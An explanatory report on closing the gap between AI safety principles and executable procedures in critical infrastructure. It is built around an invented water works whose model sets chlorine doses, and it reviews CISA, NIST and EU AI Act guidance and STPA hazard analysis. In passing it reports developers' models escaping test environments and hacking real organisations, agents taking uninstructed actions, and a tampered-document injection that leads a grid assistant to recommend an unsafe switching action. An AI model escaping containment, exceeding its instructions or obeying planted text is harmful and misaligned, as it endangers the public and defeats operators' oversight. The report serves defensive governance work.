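# From AI safety principles to operating procedures in critical infrastructure

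## What the gap is and which systems it concerns

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. The companies that run these systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand and plan maintenance, and some now let it control equipment. Government agencies say in their published safety principles that AI should be robust and transparent, and that people should monitor and oversee it. The principle-to-procedure gap is the failure to turn these principles into steps that staff or machines can carry out.

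From here on, the example is an invented water works that supplies 200,000 people. Every 5 minutes, or 288 times a day, a machine-learning model (version 14, running on site) sets the chlorine dose. The plant controller, a much simpler computer, rejects any dose outside 0.8 to 2.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L). An analyser measures the result 5 minutes after dosing. The water leaves the contact tank, where the chlorine disinfects it, 40 minutes after dosing. The conventional alternative to the model is a fixed rule that sets the dose in proportion to flow. The previous version of the model, 13, was trained on data from before the works had its second water source. A separate language-model assistant, hosted on a vendor's computers, reads the manuals and the shift log and drafts instructions for staff. One operator is on duty at night.

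Suppose the chlorine reading begins to fall at three in the morning. Company policy is to "ensure human oversight", and in a sense the company has complied, because an operator is monitoring the system. But the operator has only 35 minutes from the first low reading until that water leaves the tank, and the policy doesn't help them decide what to do. The analyser may be faulty, in which case raising the dose would be a mistake. If the model is at fault, the operator needs to know whether one person may overrule it at night, what to run in its place and whom to call.

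### The gap and the evidence for it

The term comes from *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review ("systematization of knowledge") of AI security in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO. According to the review, high-level principles often never become executable procedures. Operators then have no instructions for five tasks they may face while the plant keeps running: logging, escalation, fallback, quarantine and rollback.

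Each of the five raises a concrete question at the water works. Logging means deciding which readings, settings and model version to store with each of the 288 daily doses. Escalation means passing a problem to a person with the authority to decide on it, and at night that person is probably asleep. Fallback means running the process by conventional automation, here the flow rule, or having the operator run it by hand. Quarantine means cutting a suspect model off from data, tools and users while keeping it intact for investigation; deleting version 14 would destroy the evidence. Rollback means restoring an earlier version together with the data, settings and software it needs. Version 13, the obvious candidate, may be a bad one because it has never handled water from the second source.

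Thapa and colleagues list this gap with three others that keep research from reaching practice. In the prototype-to-infrastructure gap, tools for tracing, auditing and monitoring models are still prototypes or adaptations from office computing, while infrastructure operators need tools that work on old and vendor-controlled equipment. The experimental-assumption-to-operational-constraint gap arises because researchers evaluate safeguards without conditions such as continuous operation and incomplete measurements, which determine whether a plant can use them. The framework-to-accountability gap arises because overlapping security, safety, privacy and procurement frameworks divide responsibility differently, so it may be unclear who approves a model update or orders the fallback.

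Thapa and colleagues reviewed published literature and did not survey operating companies. They searched literature from January 2015 to January 2026, screened 250 records, retained 226 and coded them against fifty questions under five headings. They ask readers to treat their discussion of the gaps as a synthesis "rather than as a prevalence claim". The paper gives reasons to expect the gap and explains why it would matter, but it cannot show how many companies have it. The evidence for this gap is also thinner than 226 records might suggest. Records could count under several headings, and 35 bear on the capacity of organisations to respond, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. The passage that defines the gap cites two works, a review of agentic AI and a governance model for infrastructure under European law.

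Testimony from industry supports this. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it did and why. Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, similarly writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) that too many organisations cannot establish the root cause when something goes wrong in their plants. Both claims are impressions, and Lee's company sells monitoring. Still, a company that cannot reconstruct what its AI did has presumably not decided what to log.

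Thapa and colleagues write about frontier AI, by which they mean large general-purpose systems such as language models and agents, as distinct from narrow models built for one task. Their definition covers the water works' drafting assistant but not its dosing model. Extending the gap to the dosing model is therefore an inference, though it seems a safe one. The dosing model needs a log, a fallback and a way to revert to an earlier version at least as much as a text generator does, because its mistakes reach the town's water without anyone reviewing them first.

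### Where AI sits in a plant

The dosing model acts on the water through operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller calculates a correction from the measurement and a target, called the set point, and an actuator such as a valve or pump carries out the correction. Loops can be nested, with an outer loop supplying the set point for an inner one. At the water works, the model is in the outer loop. It sets the dose, and the plant controller makes the pump deliver it.

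Engineers commonly draw a plant as a stack of levels called the Purdue model, with the physical process at the bottom and the company's offices at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, used this model in joint guidance with seven partner agencies to show where AI is usually found. The third column below applies the model to the water works.

| Level | Equipment | At the water works | Typical AI |
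|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump | Usually none, but the devices supply data for models |
| 1: local controllers | Computers that regulate one process | Plant controller with its dose limits | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and supervisory software | Operator's screen, dosing model | Predictive models that flag early signs of equipment trouble |
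| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives and site management systems | Store of past readings | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company systems | Connection to the vendor's assistant | Language models and agents |

A predictive model, such as the dosing model, estimates a number or a category from data. A large language model generates text in response to a prompt, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An AI agent is software that uses either kind of model to make decisions and start actions on its own. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce plausible falsehoods.

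The table shows where software runs, which is a poor guide to where it has effects. The assistant runs on a vendor's computers outside the plant, but an instruction it drafts can reach the operator within moments and affect the water soon after. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case for an electricity grid. An attacker tampers with a document that an assistant consults, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The assistant does not need any connection to the switches for this to happen.

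Whether an AI system advises or acts matters more for designing procedures than the level does. CISA and ASD's ACSC call these two kinds of system passive and active. A company can put a passive system's recommendations through its existing process for approving changes. The agencies caution that with an active system, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

Both kinds are in use at the Korean public water company K-water, a real counterpart to the invented works. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a process in which sensors measure the water, a supervisory system collects the data, and AI calculates control values and then operates the equipment. The company's predictive maintenance system, by contrast, analyses the vibration of pump motors and raises an alarm, and a person decides what to do. Shin (2025) reports in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* that the dosing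 software runs every one to five minutes. It sorts incoming water into ten types, predicts the right dose with models for conditions such as heavy rain or high turbidity, and applies it. K-water has set up the system at 43 metropolitan treatment plants.

Speed is a large part of the attraction. According to Shin, operators who dosed from laboratory tests and experience took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water, whereas the AI responds in real time. But during the half hour that K-water removed, somebody also looked at the numbers. Shin promises "zero human error" in the presentation but gives no error rate for the models and no count of how often staff took back control. Where AI only advises, a procedure can start when a person reads its output. At the water works, nobody will read 288 outputs a day, so the procedure has to start from a measurement.

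Agents may not stay on the business networks, where the table lists them. Lee reports, without giving numbers, that companies are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms and for mining.

Many hazardous plants have a further layer of protection, a safety instrumented system. NIST describes it as a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. It is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure there cannot disable it, although some newer designs combine the two. The system responds to measurements such as pressure or temperature, regardless of whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network caused the problem. It is therefore useful against AI faults that nobody foresaw, provided they show up in a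 measurement that has a threshold.

The dose limits at the water works offer weaker protection than this because the controller checks the dose the model requests but not the condition of the water. If organic matter in the second source uses up 0.8 mg/L of chlorine, a dose of 0.9 mg/L would pass the check but leave only 0.1 mg/L to disinfect the supply.

### Why infrastructure is a hard case

An online shop can switch off a misbehaving recommendation model or take its site down for an hour, but infrastructure operators mostly lack that option. NIST notes that unexpected outages of industrial control systems are unacceptable, that companies must often schedule planned outages days or weeks ahead, and that rebooting, the standard fix in office computing, may be ruled out. Even the safe state can be hard to identify. A chemical reactor can shut down, but shutting down a water works can leave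 200,000 people and the fire brigade without water. An instruction to turn off the AI there is incomplete unless something else is ready to set the next chemical dose within five minutes.

Continuous operation also limits testing. According to NIST, both the vendor and the user need to test a software update thoroughly before it goes into an industrial control system, and the plant may need revalidation afterwards. The time available for this is short. A company also cannot easily create the abnormal conditions it most wants to test. For example, a water utility cannot stop chlorinating a town's water to check whether an alarm works. Staff will therefore have had the least practice with several of the procedures that matter most in an emergency.

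NIST puts the lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for ordinary computing equipment. Many such systems have no error logging, and some lack the memory to add it. An instruction to "keep a full audit trail" may therefore be impossible to follow on the relevant controller.

Vendors control much of what remains. Support for OT often comes from a single supplier, and NIST points out that a company can lose it by installing third-party software, which could include a logging tool, without the vendor's approval. Thapa and colleagues collect complaints that contracts prevent forensic examination of proprietary models and that vendors do not disclose a model's lineage. The water works can copy and preserve version 14, which runs on its own premises, but the assistant exists only on the vendor's computers, and the vendor could alter or withdraw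 it overnight. Lee urges companies to ask whether they could run by hand or on older systems if that happened.

Because of these constraints, Thapa and colleagues would judge a safeguard by the total time from unsafe behaviour to confirmed containment, rather than by how quickly a detector raises an alarm.

### Six elements of an executable procedure

An instruction is executable if it states six things: the observable condition that triggers it, the person or device responsible, the action, the time limit, the record to keep, and the condition that ends it. "Ensure human oversight" states none of these. The six criteria are a working test, not a standard.

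A general rule can be far more definite than the AI principles are, even if they are general on purpose because no government agency knows the pipework of every plant and somebody on site has to write the details. The US drinking-water rule in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), *§ 141.72 Disinfection*, applies to systems that draw on surface water, whatever their layout. It says the disinfectant left in water entering the supply may not be below 0.2 mg/L for more than 4 hours. Systems that do not filter their water must also have either redundant equipment to keep disinfection going, with an alarm and backup power that starts automatically, or a device that automatically stops delivery whenever the level is under 0.2 mg/L. If a state finds that stopping delivery would endanger health or interfere with firefighting, the system must have the redundant equipment.

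The shut-off rule comes close to passing the test. It has a trigger that an instrument can read, a device, an action and, in the word "whenever", a time limit. A works would still have to decide what to record and who confirms that delivery may resume. Regulators could be this specific because 0.2 mg/L means the same thing in every plant, but there is no common unit for a model's misbehaviour. The rule also covers only the water. At the invented works, a shut-off could stop the under-chlorinated water from reaching anyone, but version 14 would still set another dose five minutes later.

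## What current guidance and law require, and where they stop

The water works has four main texts to guide its use of the model that sets the chlorine dose. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners published joint guidance on AI in OT in December 2025. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is for organisations of every kind. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, covers AI agents that act outside their instructions. These three are voluntary. The fourth, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, is binding, but its main duties for infrastructure do not apply yet.

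The table shows which of the six elements of an executable procedure each text supplies for the five tasks. For the key practices, the response and recovery entries are the headline actions.

| | OT guidance | NIST framework | Key practices | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Record: inputs, outputs, timestamps and a separate identity for the AI | Action: monitor the system in use | Action: collect, retain and analyse evidence | Device, action and storage time: the system logs events automatically, and the company keeps the logs for at least six months |
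| Escalation | Action: assign roles and responsibilities | Action: assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating the system | Action: set criteria and severity scores for incidents | Trigger, person and action: a company that suspects a risk informs the provider and the authority |
| Fallback | Trigger without a value; action: revert to conventional automation or manual control | Trigger without a value; action: disengage or deactivate | Action: mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Trigger without a value; action: suspend use |
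| Quarantine | None | None | Action: block, contain or terminate the agent | None |
| Rollback | Trigger without a value; action: restore from a backup | Action: plan for recovery | End condition: verify containment before restarting | Action: the provider corrects, disables or recalls a non-compliant system |

Most cells contain an action, but few contain the values, time limits or end conditions that an operator would need to look up.

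### Thresholds without values

The joint guidance fits the dosing model best, because the agencies wrote it for companies that run physical processes and had machine-learning models in mind as well as language models. Some of their recommendations are concrete enough to act on, such as logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps and giving the AI an identity in the log distinct from any ordinary user or machine. If version 14 and the operator's screen both write to the plant controller through one shared account, nobody can tell from the controller's log whether a model or a person lowered the dose.

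The agencies also tell companies to write standard operating procedures for AI-related operations, interventions and incidents. Companies should keep a known good state, meaning a recorded configuration that they have shown to work safely and can restore. They should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Their existing safety and incident processes should cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

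Suppose an engineer at the water works tries to write the fallback procedure from this guidance alone. The agencies' trigger is outputs that "fall below performance and safety thresholds", but the engineer has to supply the thresholds. The guidance is clear about the action, which is to go back to conventional automation or manual control. What to record is partly clear, since the inputs and outputs are already in the log. The agencies don't say who orders the change, how quickly it has to happen or what would allow version 14 to resume.

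Two companies could fill in those blanks very differently and both follow the guidance. One might program the plant controller to switch to the flow rule after two low readings. The other might have the operator note the readings and leave the decision to the chief engineer, who arrives at eight. If the trouble began at three, version 14 would set 60 more doses before the engineer arrived.

The guidance on the known good state has a similar weakness. The agencies want companies to know when to restore a system from a backup. A stored copy of version 13 would satisfy that wording, even though version 13 was in a good state when the works had one source of water. The agencies warn that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance, but they don't connect this warning to the choice of backup. They also give no specific guidance on quarantine. They want logs that will support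 a forensic analysis, but they don't describe how to cut off a suspect model and preserve it.

The guidance includes numerical limits and targets in a worked example about maintaining an industrial generator. A fictional company wants AI to detect likely failures 30 days ahead. Data collection must not use more than 80 per cent of network bandwidth. The company will consider the project a success if downtime falls by 25 per cent, maintenance costs fall by 15 per cent and overall equipment effectiveness, a combined measure of availability, speed and quality, improves by 10 per cent. The example is a good model for writing requirements because it names stakeholders, states a risk (replacing equipment too early) and sets targets that can be checked.

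But nearly all of these figures help a company decide whether the system is worth having, and a technician could not use any of them to decide when to stop trusting it. The requirement that most affects daily use is that false alarms should be "rare", but no figure is given for "rare". At the water works, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of doses would interrupt staff about three times a day, and whether that counts as rare probably depends on who has to answer the alarm.

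The generator is also an easy case because a forecast 30 days ahead gives a planner time to get a second opinion. The agencies' other worked example, on monitoring a maintenance model, is similarly easy. The AI has read-only access to plant data, a statistical check looks for outliers in its predictions, and staff see the results on a dashboard. Neither example covers an AI that makes changes in the plant, where there is little time for review.

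For AI that controls equipment, the agencies advise companies to limit its use without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. Nobody at the water works could take part in 288 dosing decisions a day. As an alternative, the agencies suggest building in points where a person intervenes, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the state of the plant. That seems right for the water works, but the engineer still doesn't have the thresholds.

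The most nearly complete instruction in the guidance is that a vendor should disclose any signs it finds that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This instruction has a trigger, a responsible party and an action, so a company could copy it into a contract and add a deadline. The agencies also suggest that contracts should state when the company may disable AI features, and that companies should ask whether a product can run without a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud. Clauses like these may be the water works' only means of control over the drafting assistant.

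The agencies left these blanks partly because they had few existing standards to draw on. They note that current international AI standards broadly suit office computing, and they list the lack of standards for OT as a separate challenge. The three technical standards they list, all from the European standards body ETSI, cover securing AI systems against attack. Drift, where a dosing model loses accuracy because the process has changed since training, is a different problem that can occur without an attacker.

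### A general framework and a plan for a specific one

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is even more general. It lists outcomes instead of steps, grouped under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). One outcome under "manage", which comes close to the water works' problem, is that a company should have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system that does not perform as intended, and should assign responsibility for using them. Another is that the company should have a monitoring plan that includes override, incident response, recovery and change management.

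An auditor could check both outcomes by asking to see the mechanism and the plan. But NIST wrote the framework as much for a bank's lending model as for a system that controls chlorine dosing, and a water plant can't put off treatment until morning the way a bank can put off loan applications.

NIST has begun work on an infrastructure version, or "profile", of its AI Risk Management Framework. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, sets out the profile's intended scope. The profile would cover old equipment, widely scattered sites, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. It would also help companies tell vendors what they need from an AI system in terms the vendors can act on.

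One directly relevant example in the note is a plant-monitoring system that staff check for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity". Water from the second source is outside that region for version 13, so a company that had written the region down would know not to restore that version. Another example is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully when conditions turn bad and alerts its human supervisors to take further measures. Sheh and Stanley describe what good systems would be like, but not what the supervisor does after the alert.

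They also invite readers to tell NIST about gaps in "practical, actionable guidance". This invitation is weak evidence about how many companies have the problem, but it suggests that NIST does not consider its existing framework sufficient. NIST's web page for the *Concept Note*, last updated on 7 April, offered the note and a mailing list and promised a discussion channel, but it had no draft of the profile.

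NIST is also revising its guide to OT security. In September it released a draft, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), and took comments until 30 November. The draft has a longer introduction to the sectors that use OT, now including water and wastewater, and adds material on managing equipment and monitoring networks. NIST does not mention AI in its announced list of changes. A water company may therefore get better advice on monitoring its network from this revision, but still have to wait for the profile for guidance on its AI model.

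### Practices for agents that exceed their instructions

NIST, NSA and CISA issued the ten practices in October 2026 in response to incidents at AI developers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the companies that disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI), which according to Johnson is now the US government's preferred term for AI.

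Several of the preparations are specific enough to implement as system settings. Companies should give an agent access only to what its task requires, restrict its network connections to a list of permitted destinations where they can, and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. They should build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. They should also write a policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, build infrastructure to enforce it automatically, and run drills. The water works could apply much of this to the drafting assistant by letting it read the manuals and the shift log but giving it no network route to the plant controller.

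The response practices are to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), a summary for the industrial-security press, presents these as a sequence, with evidence first. The agencies want companies to consult the practices continuously, so the numbers do not necessarily set an order of work. A plant operator with 35 minutes before the water leaves the tank could not follow that order anyway, because the problem has to be contained at once. The evidence will survive only if logging is already automatic.

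By the six-element test, the document is strongest on recovery. It says companies should verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes activity. This is an end condition, the element the OT guidance omits entirely. Johnson adds that the agencies want policies on when to take a model or test offline, and want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the relevant risks.

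An operating company should probably follow that advice about executives for restarting version 14, but not for pausing it. A restart can wait for a senior manager as long as the flow rule is dosing safely in the meantime. A pause is too urgent to wait, since the manager may be asleep for the whole 35 minutes.

It is also unclear how far the practices are meant for such a company. The agencies address them primarily to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and add that they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. But in its press release, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations using SI to adopt them. Some of the practices would make little sense at the works. For example, one is to watch for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), but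 the works does not hold its assistant's weights.

The definitions narrow the guidance's scope more than its intended audience does. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies or controls set for it. They do consider physical processes, and mention agents that manipulate actuators without authority. But an SI agent, as they define it, typically includes a generative model and has discretion over a range of actions, whereas version 14 produces one number. If version 14 drifts and outputs 0.9 mg/L when 1.6 is needed, it is still doing what the company instructed it to do, within its limits, but doing it badly. That failure would not be a control incident, even though it could leave two hundred thousand people with under-treated water.

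Thapa and colleagues imagined an attacker using a tampered document to plant instructions for a grid operator's assistant. That attack would not obviously count as a control incident either. The agencies treat actions that follow from planted instructions as instructed by the attacker, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. This is reasonable if the aim is to study agents that go wrong on their own. But a company that used this definition to decide when to respond would have no procedure for drift and possibly none for sabotage. It would do better to start from the effect on the water and work out the cause afterwards.

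Companies must also write their own severity scores for incidents, an area the agencies list for future work. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, quotes the US government's AI Action Plan, which commits the government to promoting AI incident response within existing doctrine to minimize the harm AI failures do to critical services. The future tasks listed in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) include updating NIST's incident-response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of those who develop, deploy and use models. Clarifying those responsibilities would help settle whether the water works or the vendor has to act first when the assistant goes wrong.

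### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives some of the same ideas legal force. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The dosing model would seem to qualify, because under-chlorinated water can make people ill. This is slightly less certain because the preamble describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and a water treatment works does need something to set the dose. The assistant, which only drafts text for staff, is less likely to qualify.

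The law divides the duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service, while the deployer uses it. A waterworks that built version 14 itself would be both.

Providers have to design high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Both providers and deployers have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which for the water works means the records of more than 50,000 doses. The Act leaves open what counts as an event. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, the same article requires the log to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. It has no such list for infrastructure, so a log of the 288 daily doses with no chlorine readings might comply,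 but it would be of little use to anyone trying to find out what went wrong.

The oversight duties follow a similar pattern. The provider has to build the system so that its overseers can disregard or override its output and can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The deployer has to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it. This is more useful to the night shift than "ensure human oversight", because if the operator on duty is the overseer, the company must have given the operator authority to intervene, and an inspector could ask to see where it did so.

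Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. Separate deadlines apply to reports of serious incidents. The duty to suspend is the closest thing in the Act to a fallback procedure, but like the OT guidance, it leaves the company to decide what counts as a reason and to have another way of dosing ready. On robustness, the Act says that technical redundancy *may* include backup and fail-safe plans, whereas the American chlorine rule requires some works to have redundant equipment.

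A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, so their wording matters more than that of voluntary guidance. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include water supply.

The delay is largely due to unfinished technical standards. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, and these standards are supposed to give terms such as "event" or "robustness" a testable meaning. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025, and the European Commission gave the missing standards as a reason for postponement. A water company that wants to prepare early can work from the text of the law, but until the standards are complete it has to guess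 how an assessor will interpret it.

### Why the wording is general, and what it still requires

It makes sense to write in general terms because a rule that suits one plant can do damage at another. A national rule that staff must respond to a suspect model by restoring the previous version would be short and easy to inspect, and many software companies would call it good practice. But at the invented works, it would put version 13 in charge of water it has never handled. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that each sector has its own safety states and procedures, and that timing requirements for AI systems vary significantly between sectors.

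Fixed rules also become outdated. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details of how companies carry out their practices, which is hard to dispute when models change several times a year. For example, a log format designed for dosing models would have had no field for the documents an assistant consulted. Staff also waste time complying with outdated rules.

The company also knows its own process. CISA and ASD's ACSC say it takes the expertise of the people who run the plant to capture specialised knowledge, including the unusual situations that matter for safety.

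These are reasons to let the company choose the numbers, but it still has to choose them before the operator needs them and write them where the operator will find them. A regulator could require every company to have a written procedure for each of the five tasks, with all six elements filled in, and leave every value to the company. The same rule would work for a water works and a railway, and it need not change when the models do. Written procedures would also give inspectors more to examine than a policy of human oversight alone. Any inspector could see that a procedure doesn't list who decides at night, and one who knows about chlorine could also ask why the threshold is 0.3 mg/L rather than 0.5.

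One difficulty with this reply is that a company can write a procedure for the inspector and never practise it. Another is that a wrong number on paper may even be worse than no number, if an operator who would have suspected the analyser follows the sheet and raises the dose instead. Colleagues can at least find a mistake in a written number before an emergency, which they can't do with a judgement that exists only in one person's head, but they will find it only if somebody tries the procedure out.

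A more serious difficulty is that the company may not know enough to write the procedure. Its staff understand the water, but if the company bought the model, they may not know why version 14 behaves as it does. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that OT staff may lack the expertise to troubleshoot AI. A small utility may have nobody to write the procedure, and telling it to use its local knowledge would leave the procedure unwritten. In those cases the general wording serves large companies better than small ones. Regulators or trade associations could publish default values for common uses such as chlorine dosing, and a company could replace them if it showed why its own were better. Vendors would have to contribute what they know about how their models fail.

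Waiting for the finished profile or the European standards is also risky. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that companies should put safeguards in place now, before reversing course becomes difficult and prohibitively expensive. They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and write that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene. If they are right, a water works that puts off writing its manual procedure may first lose the people who know how to dose by hand.

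## Turning a principle into a procedure

To turn "ensure human oversight" into a procedure the night operator can use, an engineer should start from the harm and work backwards. The engineer first names the loss the company wants to prevent, then the hazardous state that leads to it, then the control action that prevents or ends that state. The engineer then specifies who performs the action, what they must see to perform it, and how long they have.

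Most of this order comes from Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it for working engineers.

### From the loss to the control action

In STPA, a loss is anything that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The water works faces at least two possible losses, since the water may make people ill or the town and its fire brigade may have no water. The engineer should write down both at the start, because the quickest way to prevent illness is to close the tank's outlet, and that cuts off the town's water if the outlet stays closed for long.

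A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. A suitable hazard statement here is "the works holds treated water with too little chlorine to disinfect it". Because it names no cause, it covers drift, sabotage and a change in the source water. The engineer's first attempt might instead be "version 14 gives a wrong dose", which Leveson and Thomas would reject because it names one component and one cause. An analyst who begins there can easily overlook others, such as a blocked dosing pump. They would also reject "the water is unsafe", because the statement has to define what unsafe means.

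Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the works must not hold under-chlorinated water. Leveson and Thomas add a second kind of constraint for when the first is violated. If the works does hold under-chlorinated water, it must detect this and keep the water from reaching the town. Neither constraint mentions the flow rule or the outlet valve, because engineers should state the need before choosing the equipment.

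The second step is to map who controls what. In STPA, a controller can be a person or a machine, and each controller has what Leveson and Thomas call a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process. This is unrelated to machine learning models. The night operator's process model includes the belief that the analyser works, and if that belief is wrong, even a sensible operator will take the wrong action.

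Analysts map loops, instead of only listing parts that can break, because accidents can happen when nothing has broken. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected landing. Unfolding the legs produced false signals. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. The water works could have a similar accident, with every device doing what its designers specified, if version 14 requested a dose within the limits and the second source used up most of the chlorine.

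In the third step, the analyst works out how each control action could itself be dangerous. Take "switch to the flow rule and close the outlet":

- If nobody does it, the town gets under-chlorinated water.
- If a faulty analyser prompts it, the town may lose its supply for nothing.
- It can come too late, after the water has left, or in the wrong order, so that version 14 is off before the flow rule is running and the water gets no chlorine at all.
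- The outlet can reopen too soon, with the bad water still behind it, or stay closed too long.

An instruction that says only "switch to the flow rule" deals with the first of these and none of the others.

The fourth step is to explain how each failure could happen, including cases where the controller does the right thing and the process doesn't respond. Here, the flow rule doesn't account for what is in the water, so if the second source is using up chlorine, the rule may under-dose just as version 14 did. The procedure therefore has to include another chlorine reading after the switch.

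Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. This claim calls for some caution, since Leveson is the method's leading advocate and the handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops for the evidence. But the water works only needs a method that makes it hard to forget who acts and what they have to see, even if it isn't the best method possible.

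### Actions without an owner

A variant, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), starts from a document that describes how an organisation intends to run a system. The analyst looks for control loops with missing parts, gaps in safety responsibilities, and controllers who need to coordinate. STECA suits AI policies well because a policy is often all that exists.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to a generic AI developer that lets a coding agent work on its own software. Developers do not publish a single description of their operations, so the researchers compiled one from safety frameworks and risk reports published by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Californian and European law. They then listed each control action with its controller, the process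 it affects and the feedback the controller receives. When the sources did not specify who governs something, they recorded its governance as absent instead of guessing.

The resulting 21 rows yielded about 50 findings of missing or inconsistent elements. The public documents are fairly detailed on technical safeguards such as access controls and monitoring. Most of the findings there concern quantities, for example whether people can review an agent's work soon enough if the review comes about 30 minutes after the agent finishes. The documents contain much less on management. Four control actions have no named executor:

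- owning the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting use of the model, including falling back to a weaker trusted model or to people
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for imminent threats, 24 hours

Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but that no counterpart can narrow deployment. Their own table makes the contrast less sharp, since it lists restricting the scope of deployment among the same officer's general decisions. But clearly no one is assigned the decision that matters in an emergency, which is whether to pull back a model already in use when people lose confidence in it.

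These findings are based on documents, and as Carlucci and colleagues point out, a developer may have assigned all four jobs without publishing the fact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, and the median score was 18 per cent. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The agreement between the two papers is weaker support than it looks, because they rely on much the same documents and both have authors from SaferAI.

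The engineer at the water works is better placed than either group, because the people who would know are in the building. The same exercise there, using the AI policy, the operating manual and the vendor contracts, might produce this:

| Control action | Who performs it | What they must see |
|---|---|---|
| Set the dose every 5 minutes | Version 14 | Current plant data |
| Refuse doses outside 0.8 to 2.5 mg/L | Plant controller | The requested dose |
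| Revise those limits when the source water changes | Absent | How much chlorine each source uses up |
| Take version 14 out of control at night | Absent | Chlorine readings and the state of the analyser |
| Close the outlet at night | Absent | Chlorine readings and the town's demand for water |
| Return version 14 to service | Absent | Evidence that the fault is gone |

The third row matches another finding from the AI developers' documents. Carlucci and colleagues could identify the mechanisms that enforce rules on the agent, such as a list of permitted commands, but not who writes and updates the rules. If nobody had the job of reviewing the dose limits when the works connected the second source, the plant controller would still be enforcing limits meant for different water.

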